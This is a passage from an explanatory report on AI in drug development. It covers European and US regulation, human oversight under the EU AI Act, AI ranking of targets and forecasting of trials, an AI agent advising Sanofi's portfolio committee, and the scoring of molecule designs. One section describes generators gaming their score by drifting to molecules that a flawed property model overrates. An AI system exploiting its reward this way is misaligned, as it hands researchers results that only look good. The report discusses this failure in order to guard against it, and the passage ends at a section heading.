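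For late-stage trials, the EMA expects companies to lock the model before anyone opens the data that will be used to test the drug. The model can't continue learning during the trial, and the company must consult regulators about changes. The agency is more flexible about models that monitor safety after approval, where continued learning can be useful.

The EMA generally considers AI in drug discovery low-risk because poor performance mainly hurts the company. If the results contribute to the evidence for regulators, the EMA's principles for nonclinical work apply. This reasoning is sound for a regulator whose job is to protect patients from bad medicines, but it does little to help a company decide whether to trust a model's choice of target.

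The EMA wants a human-centred approach throughout and holds companies responsible for ensuring that models and data are fit for purpose. It expects close human supervision when AI drafts or translates the official information about a medicine, because language models can produce convincing errors. It doesn't require a human in the loop for every use.

The reflection paper is not binding either, although the medicines laws and GxP rules behind it are. The industry's European federation, EFPIA, has called for risk-based guidance from the EMA on AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The agency met industry representatives on 5 October 2026, but ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek* describes the initiative as a discussion forum that introduces no binding requirements. Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing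 rules deals more specifically with AI on production lines.

### Ten shared principles

On 14 January 2026, the two agencies released ten principles for using AI to generate evidence at every phase of a drug's life (FDA, 2026). Several restate ideas from the earlier documents. Under the principles, developers should define the context of use clearly, match testing and oversight to the risk, document their data and keep monitoring the model. They should also design AI around human values, involve people from several disciplines, and explain a model's limits in plain language to its users.

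The principle on performance is the most relevant to human oversight. Under it, developers should assess the complete system, including how people interact with the AI. The FDA had already advised testing the human and the model together, and this principle extends that advice to Europe.

The principles don't specify who must approve a particular decision, and the FDA's drug centre describes them as something developers "can consider". They are mainly useful as a common starting point for a company preparing one set of evidence for both agencies. Two inspectors could still disagree about whether a reviewer who spends a minute on each output provides enough oversight.

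### Where the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Besides having the abilities that Baum and Laux describe, overseers must understand the system's capacities and limits, and be able to disregard its output or stop it safely. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context. Under a separate article, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

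Most pharmaceutical AI doesn't qualify as high-risk under the EU AI Act. A system qualifies if it is used in a listed field, such as recruitment or law enforcement, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside assessment under listed EU safety laws. Many medical devices meet the second condition, but the law on medicines is not on the list, so helping to design or manufacture a drug doesn't by itself make a model high-risk.

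The Act also has two research exemptions. The first covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It isn't limited to universities, so a drug company's own target-finding program can qualify. A general system that the company also uses to screen job applicants would not, because research isn't its sole purpose. The second exemption covers research on an AI system before it reaches the market or enters service, but not testing under real-world conditions.

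Neither exemption covers routine manufacturing, because it isn't research. It is less clear whether an exemption covers the Drug A model. A clinical trial is scientific research, but the model also directs the care of individual people, and software that does this may count as a medical device. A sponsor would be unwise to rely on the exemption without legal advice. Medicines law applies in full even to a model that is exempt from the AI Act.

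Article 14 doesn't apply to anyone yet. The Act's transparency duties, which mainly concern the labelling of AI-generated content, took effect on 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin that day too, but lawmakers postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices.

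| Use of AI | FDA draft | EMA reflection paper | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking targets for an internal decision | Excluded | Usually low risk | Research exemption normally applies |
| Predicting toxicity in an application for a trial | Covered | Covered by the principles for nonclinical work | Research exemption probably applies |
| Deciding which trial participants go home | Covered; high risk if the AI decides alone | High patient risk | May apply from August 2028 if the model is a medical device |
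| Checking fill levels in a factory | Covered | Covered | Normally outside the high-risk lists |

### Do the tiers work for agents?

Regulators designed these methods mainly for a model that answers a defined question, and critics can fairly object that an AI agent doesn't work that way. Suppose the kidney programme asks an agent to prepare the safety case for its first human trial. The agent searches the literature, runs a toxicity model, detects a warning sign, chooses a second model to investigate it and writes a summary. The company couldn't have described each model's role in advance, as step 2 requires, because the agent decided those roles during the task.

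Rating the models one at a time could also make the risk look too low, because each would seem to have limited influence if the other supported its conclusion. But the agent selected both models and might have discarded a third that disagreed, so the evidence would be less independent than it looked.

Influence also does not account for what an agent can do before anyone weighs its evidence, because it measures only how much that evidence counts.

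In August 2026 the FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026) describes the paper's framework, which has two scales. One measures how independently the device acts, from offering information to taking clinical action by itself, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that this framework would treat autonomous functions differently from those a clinician supervises continuously. The centre is also considering extra tests of how well agents carry out tasks with several steps, since nobody can test every input they might receive. The FDA's draft for drugs has no separate scale for independence, and the device paper doesn't fill that gap because it is not guidance and doesn't cover drug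 development.

Defenders of the existing approach can reply that risk comes from the decision, whatever software informs it. A company could treat the whole agent as one model answering one question, in this case whether the tablet is safe enough to give to volunteers. If all the evidence comes through the agent, its influence is high, however many models it uses. The device centre expects to keep its existing risk-based approach for generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

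This reply works only when the agent produces an answer and then waits. The company can then rate the answer, test the agent on past safety cases with known outcomes, and give the toxicologist some evidence that the agent didn't select. The company has to assess separately any actions the agent takes before it has an answer. In the kidney programme, the agent could run any prediction without approval, but a toxicologist would have to approve an order for an animal study or a change to the trial protocol.

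## Choosing targets and deciding which programmes continue

When a company chooses a drug target, it bets on a claim about human biology, and years pass before results in patients show whether the claim was right. It bets on the same claim again, with more evidence and much more money, when it pays for the next trial of a drug aimed at that target. Companies make both decisions largely on their own. The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery, and although a regulator can refuse to allow a trial, it can't tell a company which programmes to fund. Companies now use advice from AI systems in both decisions, so each company has to work out how far to trust it.

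### How AI ranks targets

In the kidney programme, the biologists already had an enzyme in mind. They could instead have asked a program to rank every human gene as a possible target for treating kidney scarring.

The program would probably start with expression data, which show how active each gene is in a tissue. It would compare samples from scarred and healthy kidneys and raise the score of genes whose activity differs. It would then add genetic data on inherited DNA variants that are more common in people with the disease. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the whole genome for such variants. Most of the variants it finds have small effects, and the program often has to estimate which gene a variant influences. The gene is usually clearer in Mendelian diseases, where a fault in a single gene can cause the disease. Finally, language models would extract links between genes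 and diseases from articles, patents and grant records.

The program combines these scores into one ranking. Insilico's PandaOmics does this partly with a knowledge graph that focuses on causal links between genes and disease (Borfitz, 2023, *AI-Powered inClinico Aims To Solve The Phase 2-To-3 Transition Problem*). Some teams add business criteria. Foley's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection* summarises a review by Pun and colleagues that considers patents, commercial prospects and competitors alongside biology and safety. Foley points out that a team may then choose a target it can patent over one with stronger scientific support. That may be reasonable, but if the program merges all the criteria into a single number, the committee can't tell that it is favouring patentability over scientific support.

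Popular genes tend to do well in these rankings because scientists have written more about them. Insilico's trial-forecasting program, inClinico, displays government grants and total funding among the information behind its target score. Heavy funding may mean that a gene is promising, or only that it is fashionable. Successful drugs are also concentrated on a small share of targets. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) counted 450 targets with at least one marketed drug, and 42 of them accounted for 39% of the target-disease pairs that had led to a marketed product. A program that learns from past successes therefore learns disproportionately about a few well-known targets. Users can filter for novelty, but they then get targets with less evidence behind them.

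The data can also lack biological context. A kidney sample contains many types of cell, and an average across all of them can hide a change in the one type that causes the scarring. Laboratory models have a similar weakness. In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues describe how cancer researchers spent decades testing drugs on fast-growing cells that were easy to keep in culture. The drugs they found worked well in the rare cancers that grow this way, such as childhood leukaemias, but gave limited benefit in most others. An AI system trained on those experiments would learn which drugs kill fast-growing cells, and its developers could mistake that for knowledge of which drugs work against cancer in general.

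Mihee Kim, a biologist who has led discovery teams at two companies, notes in Drug Discovery Online's *AI Vs. Humans In Novel Drug Target Identification* (2025) that cell lines change genetically over time and that mice in Maine may behave differently from mice in Colorado, yet databases often omit these details. Kim adds that many failed experiments never reach a database. Hayes-Mota makes a similar point about patient data in *AI And Drug Development Decisions*. A model trained mainly on data from patients of European ancestry can give a target a high confidence score without warning that the evidence may not apply to other patients.

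Correlation is the hardest of these problems to fix. A gene may be more active in scarred kidneys because it causes scarring, because scarring switches it on, or because the body is using it to repair the damage. A drug that blocked a repair gene would make the patient worse. The expression data would look the same in all three cases, so collecting more samples won't distinguish them. Researchers have to alter the gene's activity in a suitable model and see how that affects the scarring.

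Using a language model to do the ranking introduces further errors. Zhavoronkov and colleagues concede that current agents are overconfident and too sensitive to how a user words a question. The kidney team could easily test for this sensitivity by asking for the same ranking in five different ways. If the leading targets change each time, the team shouldn't rely much on any of the lists.

### What human genetics adds

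Genetic evidence partly solves the problem of correlation. People inherit their variants before they fall ill, so the disease can't have caused the variant. If people born with a less active version of the enzyme rarely develop kidney scarring, that is rough evidence that the company's planned drug could prevent scarring by making the enzyme less active.

Minikel and colleagues measured how much genetic evidence helps. They took 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes and checked each against 81,939 known links between genes and human traits. About 7% of the pairings had genetic support. Among programmes that had entered Phase I, those with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to reach the market as those without.

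The advantage varied with the type of evidence. It was 3.7-fold for the main catalogue of Mendelian diseases, and for GWAS evidence it increased with confidence that researchers had identified the right gene. The size of a variant's effect made no significant difference, so a programme that discards variants with small effects may be missing good targets. Genetic support helped most in Phases II and III, when trials test whether a drug works, and least in Phase I, as one would expect if genetics identifies relevant targets.

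Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), in *ct-validation*, used their own software to reproduce the 2.6 figure from the same commercial trial data, and got 2.9 from a carefully curated public source. But when they pooled several public sources, the advantage fell to about 1.5, and Mendelian evidence went from the strongest type of genetic evidence to the weakest. They attribute most of the fall to the broader and less precise list of diseases in the pooled data. The benefit looks real, but its size depends on how researchers assemble the trial records. An AI system that learns from pooled registries could underrate the best genetic evidence.

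Most of these genetic links were discovered after the drug programmes had begun, so the studies mainly show that successful targets turn out to have genetic support. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore treats the benefit of choosing targets by their genetic support as uncertain. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, partly address this by testing whether genetic evidence predicted later successes. They found that Mendelian evidence did.

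Even a true advantage of 2.6 doesn't mean that a gene linked to a disease will probably make a good target. The figure describes programmes that had already reached patients, after companies had rejected many other ideas. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues also started with the genes linked to the disease and counted how many were targets of marketed drugs. Of 19 genes with Mendelian evidence, four were. The 217 genes linked by GWAS research before 2020 included only one more, and the 645 added by later studies included two. Some of the others may yet produce drugs, but the committee learns very little from a program that labels all 862 GWAS genes "genetically supported".

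The direction of an effect, meaning whether a variant increases or reduces a gene's function, also matters, and software often ignores it. Minikel and colleagues did not consider it because most of their datasets lacked this information. Kostiuk and colleagues' program discards it even where one source supplies it. OrchestRA's diabetes project shows the risk, because the proposed drug would probably have blocked a protein already in short supply. A biologist should check the direction of every genetic link before a company spends money on the target.

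### Testing the targets that AI proposes

In a convincing test, researchers would record a program's ranking of targets before any experiments began. They would then pursue some of its top targets alongside others that scientists had chosen unaided, and compare how the resulting drugs performed in patients.

Most available tests are much easier to pass. TargetBench, for instance, scores a list of predicted targets on how many established targets the list includes and on whether the others look suitable for drug development. Kostiuk and colleagues note that TargetBench doesn't test whether those targets succeed in clinical trials. A program can do well on the first measure by rediscovering well-known targets, which is another form of the same bias towards popular genes.

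Rentosertib's target has come closer to a real test, but it is a single case with no comparison group. Company announcements add little evidence. Hudson (2026), then chief executive of the French drug company Sanofi, wrote in *Sanofi CEO* that machine learning combined with laboratory research had helped the company discover ten new targets in a year. The number measures the system's output, but it will be years before anyone knows how many of the ten were right.

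AI can shorten only part of that wait. Minikel and colleagues cite earlier work which found that programmes inspired by genetic evidence took an average of 13 years from the discovery of the genetic link to reach a first trial, and 21 years to reach approval. Faster chemistry would shorten those times, but patients with a slowly progressing disease would still need months or years of treatment before a trial could show a benefit.

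### Why most selected candidates still fail

Even an accurate model selects more failures than successes when good candidates are rare. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 would succeed if developed. Its model selects 80% of the candidates that would succeed (its sensitivity) and rejects 80% of those that would fail (its specificity). The model therefore selects 80 candidates that would succeed and 180 that would fail.

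The model selects 80 of the 100 good candidates and wrongly selects 180 (20%) of the 900 poor ones. The company now has 260 candidates, of which 80, or about 31%, will succeed. That is about three times the success rate of choosing at random, but more than two-thirds of the selected candidates will still fail.

| Model | Good candidates selected | Poor candidates selected | Share of selected that succeed |
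|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sensitivity, 80% specificity | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 70% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 70 | 270 | 21% |
| 60% sensitivity, 60% specificity | 60 | 360 | 14% |
| 80% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 80% and 80%, but only 20 of the 1,000 would succeed | 16 | 196 | 8% |

The weakest model in the table is hardly better than choosing at random, even though it is right 60% of the time. The last row more closely resembles the choice of a new target, where far fewer than one idea in ten leads to a drug. Improving specificity helps most because poor candidates far outnumber good ones.

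Generating more candidates does not make up for a weak model. If the company gives the weakest model 10,000 candidates, the model will select 4,200, and 14% of those will succeed, as before. The company could raise the passing score to keep only the best-ranked few, but the ranking would still be poor. Scannell and colleagues analyse this trade-off using "predictive validity", the correlation between a method's scores and how useful the candidates are in patients. When good candidates are rare, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve the results more than testing ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many candidates.

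Around 1930, researchers looking for antibiotics tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets and found fewer useful drugs. Generative AI can propose molecules by the thousand, which gives companies a similar temptation to favour quantity.

The same arithmetic shows when a human review is worth having. If a biologist reviews the 260 selected candidates and is exactly as accurate as the model, but her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, she keeps 64 of the 80 good ones and 36 of the 180 poor ones. 64% of the final list will then succeed, but the two checks together have lost 36 of the original 100 good candidates. If she always agrees with the model, the share stays at 31%. Most real reviewers fall between these two cases, because they have read the same papers that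 the model learned from.

### Forecasting trial results

Later in the pipeline, AI systems predict whether a planned trial will succeed. They have more data to learn from than systems used at earlier stages, because public registries describe many thousands of completed trials.

Developers usually train these models on past trials with known outcomes. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* lists the usual inputs: the trial's design, its eligibility rules, the drug's target and the history of similar drugs. One well-known model, HINT, combines information about the molecule, the disease and the eligibility rules. Its F1 scores were 0.665 in Phase I, 0.620 in Phase II and 0.847 in Phase III. The F1 score combines the share of successes that a model finds with the share of its predicted successes that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Because the score also rises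 when successes are common, HINT's Phase III result is less impressive than it looks. In a group of trials where 55% succeed, predicting success every time would score 0.71.

Insilico has published more detail than most companies about how it tested its system, inClinico. Borfitz describes inClinico as three scoring models, which assess the choice of target, the design of the trial and the eligibility rules. The program combines their results into an overall probability of success. Its developers trained it on more than 55,000 Phase II trials. Users can see which features raised or lowered a score. For one trial by Corcept Therapeutics, the design score was only 29%, partly because the company planned to enrol 70 people. A committee can act on an explanation like that, for instance by asking a statistician whether 70 people are enough.

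Insilico first tested the program on past trials, training the models on trials from 1995 to 2017 and having them predict results that became public between 2018 and 2021. The area under the curve (AUC) was up to 0.88. The AUC is the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen successful trial higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For drugs that were the first to use a particular mechanism, the AUC fell to about 0.72.

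A committee would choose trials much better with the more accurate version. If the scores of successes and failures both follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.88 corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 80% each, and an AUC of 0.72 to about 66%. In Norstella's figures, 28% of Phase II programmes advance. At that rate, about 61% of the trials selected by the more accurate version would succeed, compared with 43% for the less accurate one. About one in six of the trials that the less accurate version rejected would also have succeeded. The kidney programme would get the less accurate version because its target is new.

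Another weakness of tests on past trials is that later knowledge can leak into the model. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports that inClinico's developers used the language model GPT-3.5 to help select biological targets from publications. GPT-3.5's training data included text written after 2018, so it may have included some of the results that inClinico was supposed to predict.

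Insilico's date-stamped forecasts avoid this problem, because the company published them before the results existed. In 2022 it released predictions for more than 40 Phase II trials that small and medium-sized biotechnology companies were running. By August 2023, 14 of the trials had reported results, and Insilico counted its predictions for 11 of them, or 79%, as correct.

This is the right way to test such a program, but with only 14 trials, the 95% range for the true accuracy runs from about 52% to 92%. If 28% of such trials succeed, someone who predicted failure every time would be right about 72% of the time, or in 10 trials out of 14. Insilico also judged success by how the company's share price moved, and a price can fall after a good result if investors had hoped for a better one. The forecasts may well be useful, but the published test can't show that they are better than always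 predicting failure.

Another problem is that many studies label a drug a "success" if it moves to the next phase. Minikel and colleagues use this definition for their phase-by-phase results, although they base their headline figure on drugs that reached the market. Moving to the next phase is partly a committee's decision, so a model trained on such labels learns which drugs committees like as well as which drugs work. If committees tend to continue weak programmes, the model will learn to recommend continuing them too.

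### AI in the committee room

Sanofi has described its use of AI in these decisions more openly than most companies. According to Paul Hudson, members of its drug development committee first hear an AI agent's assessment of whether to move a drug into further trials. The agent compares the drug with others in development and estimates what else the company could do with the money. Semafor's *How Paul Hudson runs Sanofi's AI 'Fight Club'* also reports the practice.

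Sanofi's *AI Across the R&D Value Chain* (2026) describes the agent, called Plai, which was developed in partnership with the software company Aily Labs and draws on more than a billion data points from across Sanofi. Plai predicts costs, the speed of trial recruitment and the probability of success, answers "what if" questions during the meeting, and recommends which programmes to accelerate or stop. Helen Merianos, who runs portfolio management, compares it to a colleague in an otherwise empty chair whom the others can debate. She says that humans are always in the loop and that the company has learned to be clear about who makes each decision.

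This division of work is sensible as long as the committee really does debate the agent's assessment, but two details are worrying. First, the committee hears that assessment before giving its own. People who hear an estimate before forming their own tend to stay close to it, so Sanofi would learn more from its committee if members wrote down their views beforehand. Second, Merianos says that meetings used to concentrate on validating the data, whereas automation now handles the inputs and leaves time for strategy. Checking the inputs is how a committee discovers that a project team's recruitment forecast is far too optimistic. Merianos calls the agent's view completely objective, but it can't be if the figures it receives are biased.

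Sanofi has not published how often the committee overrules Plai, or which of them proves right when they disagree. Reuters' *Sanofi appoints Belén Garijo as new CEO* (2026) reports that the company replaced Hudson in February 2026, after a year of underwhelming trial results. Those results are not evidence for or against Plai, since most of the trials would have begun well before anyone could judge its advice.

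The British company GSK takes a more limited approach that doesn't depend on AI. According to *Concept and application of the probability of pharmacological success*, GSK expects teams to present an estimate of this probability at every early decision gate. To produce the estimate, a team must list the compound's strengths and weaknesses, identify the unknowns and give a range for each uncertain quantity. A committee can examine those assumptions one at a time, which is harder to do with a model's overall score. But the paper defers the question of whether compounds with high estimates succeed more often.

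### How committees go wrong

People are not reliable judges of their own projects. Dennis Lendrem, a researcher at Newcastle University, gives an example in The Medicine Maker's *Accepting R&D Failure*. In 1990 he attended a meeting about whether to seek permission to test a new drug in people. The data looked poor, and the committee discussed running another toxicity study. Some opposed the study because it would cause delay and might produce more bad news. The company also had a quota of applications to meet that year.

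Lendrem calls this progression-seeking, as opposed to truth-seeking. He blames several biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people continue a project because of what they have already spent on it. Alacrita's *The hidden pitfalls of unconscious bias in drug development* describes a 2023 survey by Bieske and colleagues of 92 people in the industry. Most had seen a wide range of biases in decisions they took part in, and confirmation bias, misaligned incentives and excessive deference to a project's champion were among the most common. The survey records what people noticed, mostly in others, so it can't show how many wrong decisions the biases caused.

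*The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine* examines decades of Alzheimer's trials, including those of BACE inhibitors, drugs meant to reduce a protein called amyloid in the brain. A third BACE inhibitor entered Phase III after the first two had failed to show a benefit, and a fourth did so after the third had failed. The article strongly condemns these decisions, though with the advantage of hindsight. A committee could reasonably have believed that its own drug was better or that earlier trials had treated patients too late. These arguments get weaker with each failure, however, and it is hard to see what result would have persuaded these companies to stop.

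*Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug* reviews trials of sorafenib, a drug that works in some cancers. Researchers were good at confirming the uses that worked, but they kept testing the drug in lung cancer, breast cancer and glioma despite repeated disappointing results. Patients bore the burden of these further trials. Demand from doctors who had few other treatments to offer may partly explain why the testing continued.

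*Torching the Haystack* (2013) presents a mathematical model, using cost and risk data from drug companies, in which ending weak projects early reduces both the expected cost of research and the expected time to market. Lendrem adds that by 2010 companies had halved the development time of successful drugs by running tasks in parallel, but as a result had spent more on each failing drug by the time they stopped it. Companies that use AI to accelerate every programme could repeat this mistake.

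Stopping a programme that would have succeeded is a harder mistake to notice than continuing one that will fail, because nobody finds out that a rejected drug would have worked. A committee that stops too many programmes, or an AI system that recommends doing so, will therefore look rigorous.

### What structured review achieved

AstraZeneca tried to improve how its staff made decisions about drug projects. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes a review of the company's small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. The review led to the 5R framework for judging whether a project has the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. It also identified a sixth factor, the right culture. *In Vitro Cancer Models* explains that setting goals for the number of projects seemed to have harmed decisions, because teams paid less attention to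 understanding the target.

The company later reported that the share of drug candidates getting from nomination to the end of Phase III had risen from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. This large improvement shows that an organisation run by people can correct some of its own habits, but it doesn't show that the five questions caused the change. *Six decades of evidence* (2026) points out that AstraZeneca had also changed its laboratory methods, biomarkers and patient selection. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that the results cover well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and that the company's late-stage failure rate had previously been worse than the industry average. A company starting from an unusually bad period is likely to improve somewhat whatever it does.

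Commercial potential is a weak point in the framework. *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* reports AstraZeneca's warning against relying too heavily on sales forecasts, which may be wrong by the time a drug reaches the market.

A structured review also needs a way to stop a programme that has a fatal flaw but does well otherwise. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* proposes a scoring system with five categories, each rated 0, 1 or 2. The maximum total is 100 points, and a programme needs 75 to advance. One category carries 25 points, so a programme that scored zero there and was perfect elsewhere would get exactly 75 and pass. The system prevents this by stopping any programme that scores zero in certain categories, regardless of its total. A company could apply the same rule to an AI agent's overall recommendation. In the kidney programme, evidence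 that blocking the enzyme harms kidney repair should stop the programme, however large the market.

### Who should decide

The best argument for giving AI more authority is that simple algorithms often judge better than experts. Scannell and colleagues cite evidence from areas as different as spacecraft projects and exam grades. Committees are also reluctant to stop failing projects, which strengthens the argument because an algorithm has no career to protect and no attachment to money already spent.

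An algorithm needs many past cases with known outcomes. Scannell and colleagues estimate that even a formula with three inputs for judging laboratory methods would require about 70 methods whose true value researchers already knew. Models that forecast trial results can learn from tens of thousands of past trials, so there is a reasonable case for giving their estimates weight in a Phase II decision. A model that helps choose a new target has very few comparable cases to learn from, and its mistakes may not appear for a decade. People can't learn from undiscovered mistakes either, but they can ask for a new experiment when they doubt the evidence, instead of waiting for the result of a trial.

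Deciding which programmes continue depends on a company's goals as well as its forecasts. In 2014 a small Australian charity, Medicines Development for Global Health, took over moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness. Craig Rayner, who advised the charity, tells the story in BioCentury's *The War of the Claudes is coming* (2026). The disease affected around 20 million people, but the industry had abandoned the drug because it had no commercial future. The charity found another way to pay for the work, and the FDA approved the drug. An AI agent instructed to make the best use of a company's capital would have rejected moxidectin, and by that standard it would have been right. Human executives had abandoned it too, so having people in charge did not help these patients until an organisation with a different goal took over. Sanofi says that Plai factors in unmet need, but someone still has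 to decide how much future profit the company will give up for it, because a model can't derive that from data.

Someone also has to answer for that choice. When nobody does, Hayes-Mota writes, the chief data officer refers questions about an AI-selected target to the chief scientific officer, who refers them to the developers, who say that they only built a tool. He wants a named person to approve each important AI-assisted decision, and a record of every time someone overrides the system. His article is an opinion piece and offers no evidence that named approval improves decisions. These measures would at least help people find out why a company chose a target and whether anyone had doubts.

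A person should therefore lead both decisions, but under rules that make it harder to continue a failing project. Before the kidney drug's Phase II results arrive, the committee could write down the smallest benefit that would justify Phase III. Each member could record their own estimate of the drug's chance of success before seeing the agent's. If the drug fell short of that benefit and the committee still wanted to continue, the research director would have to explain why in writing, and someone with no stake in the programme would review the explanation.

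Rayner, whose company sells AI tools for these decisions, recommends that everyone work from one shared record of the evidence, so that they argue about the same facts. He also warns that a team relying on a single AI system can share its blind spots. Asking members for their own estimates first would help reveal when this happens.

The company could later check whether the committee's estimates or the agent's had been more accurate. Scannell and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of cases to distinguish a method whose scores have a 0.5 correlation with success from one with a correlation of 0.7. A company that makes ten Phase II decisions a year would need decades to collect that many, so companies would have to pool their records to get an answer in time to use it.

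## Designing and optimising the molecule

Molecular design is the part of the pipeline where a company can most safely let AI choose the next step, because chemists soon find out whether a choice was right. Someone still has to tell the AI what a good molecule is, and chemists often disagree about that.

### The design cycle

*Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as a cycle in which chemists design compounds, make them, test them in assays (laboratory tests) and analyse the results to decide what to try next.

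Suppose the kidney programme's best compound blocks the enzyme well but hardly dissolves in water. The chemists design twelve variants with a water-attracting group in different places, and a contract laboratory makes them. In tests, the group improves solubility at every position but weakens binding to the enzyme at most of them. In the next round, the chemists keep the group at the one position where it did not weaken binding, and try to reduce the compound's toxicity to liver cells. *A Modular Agentic Framework for Synthetically Constrained Multi-Objective Hit-to-Lead Optimization* (2026) identifies the central difficulty as improving the overall profile without introducing faults that later rounds have to fix.

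Designing and optimising a molecule is suitable work to delegate to AI because a bad choice wastes a few weeks and the price of a synthesis, and no patient takes the compound. The company can also check the AI's record quickly, since ten rounds of twelve compounds provide 120 predictions to compare with measurements.

The quick feedback covers only what the assays measure, and they can't show whether blocking the enzyme helps patients.

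### Turning a goal into a score

A generative model needs a number to maximise. Llompart, Guner and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmark to Bench*, describe a common way to calculate one in their design agent, MAGI. The agent converts each predicted property to a desirability between 0 (useless) and 1 (ideal), then combines the desirabilities in a weighted geometric mean. For potency (P), solubility (S), freedom from toxicity (T) and ease of synthesis (E), with weights a, b, c and d, the formula is:

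score = (P^a × S^b × T^c × E^d)^(1/(a + b + c + d))

People have to choose a scale for each property as well as its weight. The kidney team might give solubility a desirability of 0 below 10 micromolar and 1 above 100 micromolar, rising steadily in between. Even a score for ease of synthesis can reflect opinion. *Bridging Chemists and AI* (2026) describes a model that rates synthesis routes after training on patents and then on chemists' own assessments.

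Here are two invented molecules for the kidney programme:

| | Molecule A | Molecule B |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Solubility | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Freedom from toxicity | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Ease of synthesis | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| **Score with equal weights** | **0.64** | **0.69** |
| **Score with double weight on potency** | **0.69** | **0.65** |

With equal weights, B wins. If the team doubles the weight on potency, A wins. Either weighting can be reasonable. A more potent drug may work at a lower dose, but people with damaged kidneys often clear drugs slowly, so the team may care more about toxicity. Chemistry doesn't determine the weights, so the team has to choose them by thinking about the patients.

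The formula for combining the scores is also a choice. If a molecule scores zero on toxicity and a perfect 1 on three other properties, a geometric mean gives it zero overall, while a plain average gives it 0.75. MAGI lets a team set pass-or-fail limits as well, which strengths elsewhere can't offset.

Cut-offs can matter as much as weights. *MoLRSI* (2026) recounts an earlier search for antibiotics in which experts set the thresholds. Their activity threshold left 10,310 compounds. They then required a predicted toxicity score below 0.2 on each of three measures, which left 3,646. Filters for chemical structure reduced the list to 1,261. A slightly looser toxicity limit would have kept more compounds, and the experts had no formula for choosing the limit.

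### How a generator exploits its score

The score is based mostly on predicted properties, and some of the predictions are wrong. A generator keeps whatever scores well, including molecules that score well only because a model has overrated them. The problem gets worse as the search gets larger. Suppose all the molecules are equally potent and the model's errors are random, typically about threefold. The best-scoring of 100 molecules would look about 18 times as potent as it really is, and the best of 100,000 about 150 times.

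A generator that learns from its score can do worse than this, because it moves towards the kinds of molecule that the model overrates. When *PairIT* (2026) removed the penalty for straying from the starting molecule, its generator collapsed to structures that the property model overrated and that barely resembled the starting molecule. Restoring the penalty largely fixed this. The review *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) warns that hard optimisation of a simple score can produce extreme and often unrealistic structures.

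Llompart and colleagues' test of MAGI shows how much design depends on the scoring models. They replayed nine past projects from GSK, Sanofi and AstraZeneca. For each project, they gave the agent a starting compound and four related compounds that had already been measured, but withheld the compounds that the company's chemists later made. Over five rounds, the agent either proposed molecules itself, using a large language model, or ran a separate generator called REINVENT, which explored about 100,000 more structures per project.

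Six of the nine projects met their main objective. Neither method of generating molecules was consistently better, and success depended on whether the scoring models were accurate for the chemistry proposed. In one failed project, the solubility target lay outside the range of the data used to build the model. In another, the model's predictions correlated only weakly with measurements. The six successes are provisional because they were judged on predicted properties, and nobody made the agent's molecules.

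Fresh assays are the best defence against a generator that exploits errors in the predictive model. If the compounds with the highest predicted potency keep falling short in the laboratory, this is probably happening. The team should also make a few lower-ranked compounds, to find good molecules that the model wrongly rejected. Ghislat, Hernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Data-centric challenges with the application and adoption of artificial intelligence*, add that testing molecules with highly uncertain predictions may be the most effective way to improve a model in unfamiliar chemistry. A team that wants a good compound this month has an incentive to test safer candidates instead, so somebody has to reserve assay capacity for these tests.

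It also helps to keep one check out of the score. *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) gives an example from materials science, in which a generator got high scores by producing crystals made of a single element. The developers penalised this and kept a more rigorous physics calculation out of the reward so that they could use it to check the results. The kidney team could do the same with a second potency assay that works on a different principle, because some compounds interfere with the light signal that many assays measure and look potent when they aren't.

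Chemists' review exposes other faults, such as a group that would react with almost any protein or a structure that would fall apart in water. But a molecule can look sensible even when a prediction about it is badly wrong. In a blind test of 28 questions by Llompart and colleagues, four chemists couldn't distinguish the agent's molecules from the projects' real compounds. This is a good result for the agent, but it also means that a chemist who checks a list for odd structures may find nothing to object to.

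### ChatInvent at AstraZeneca

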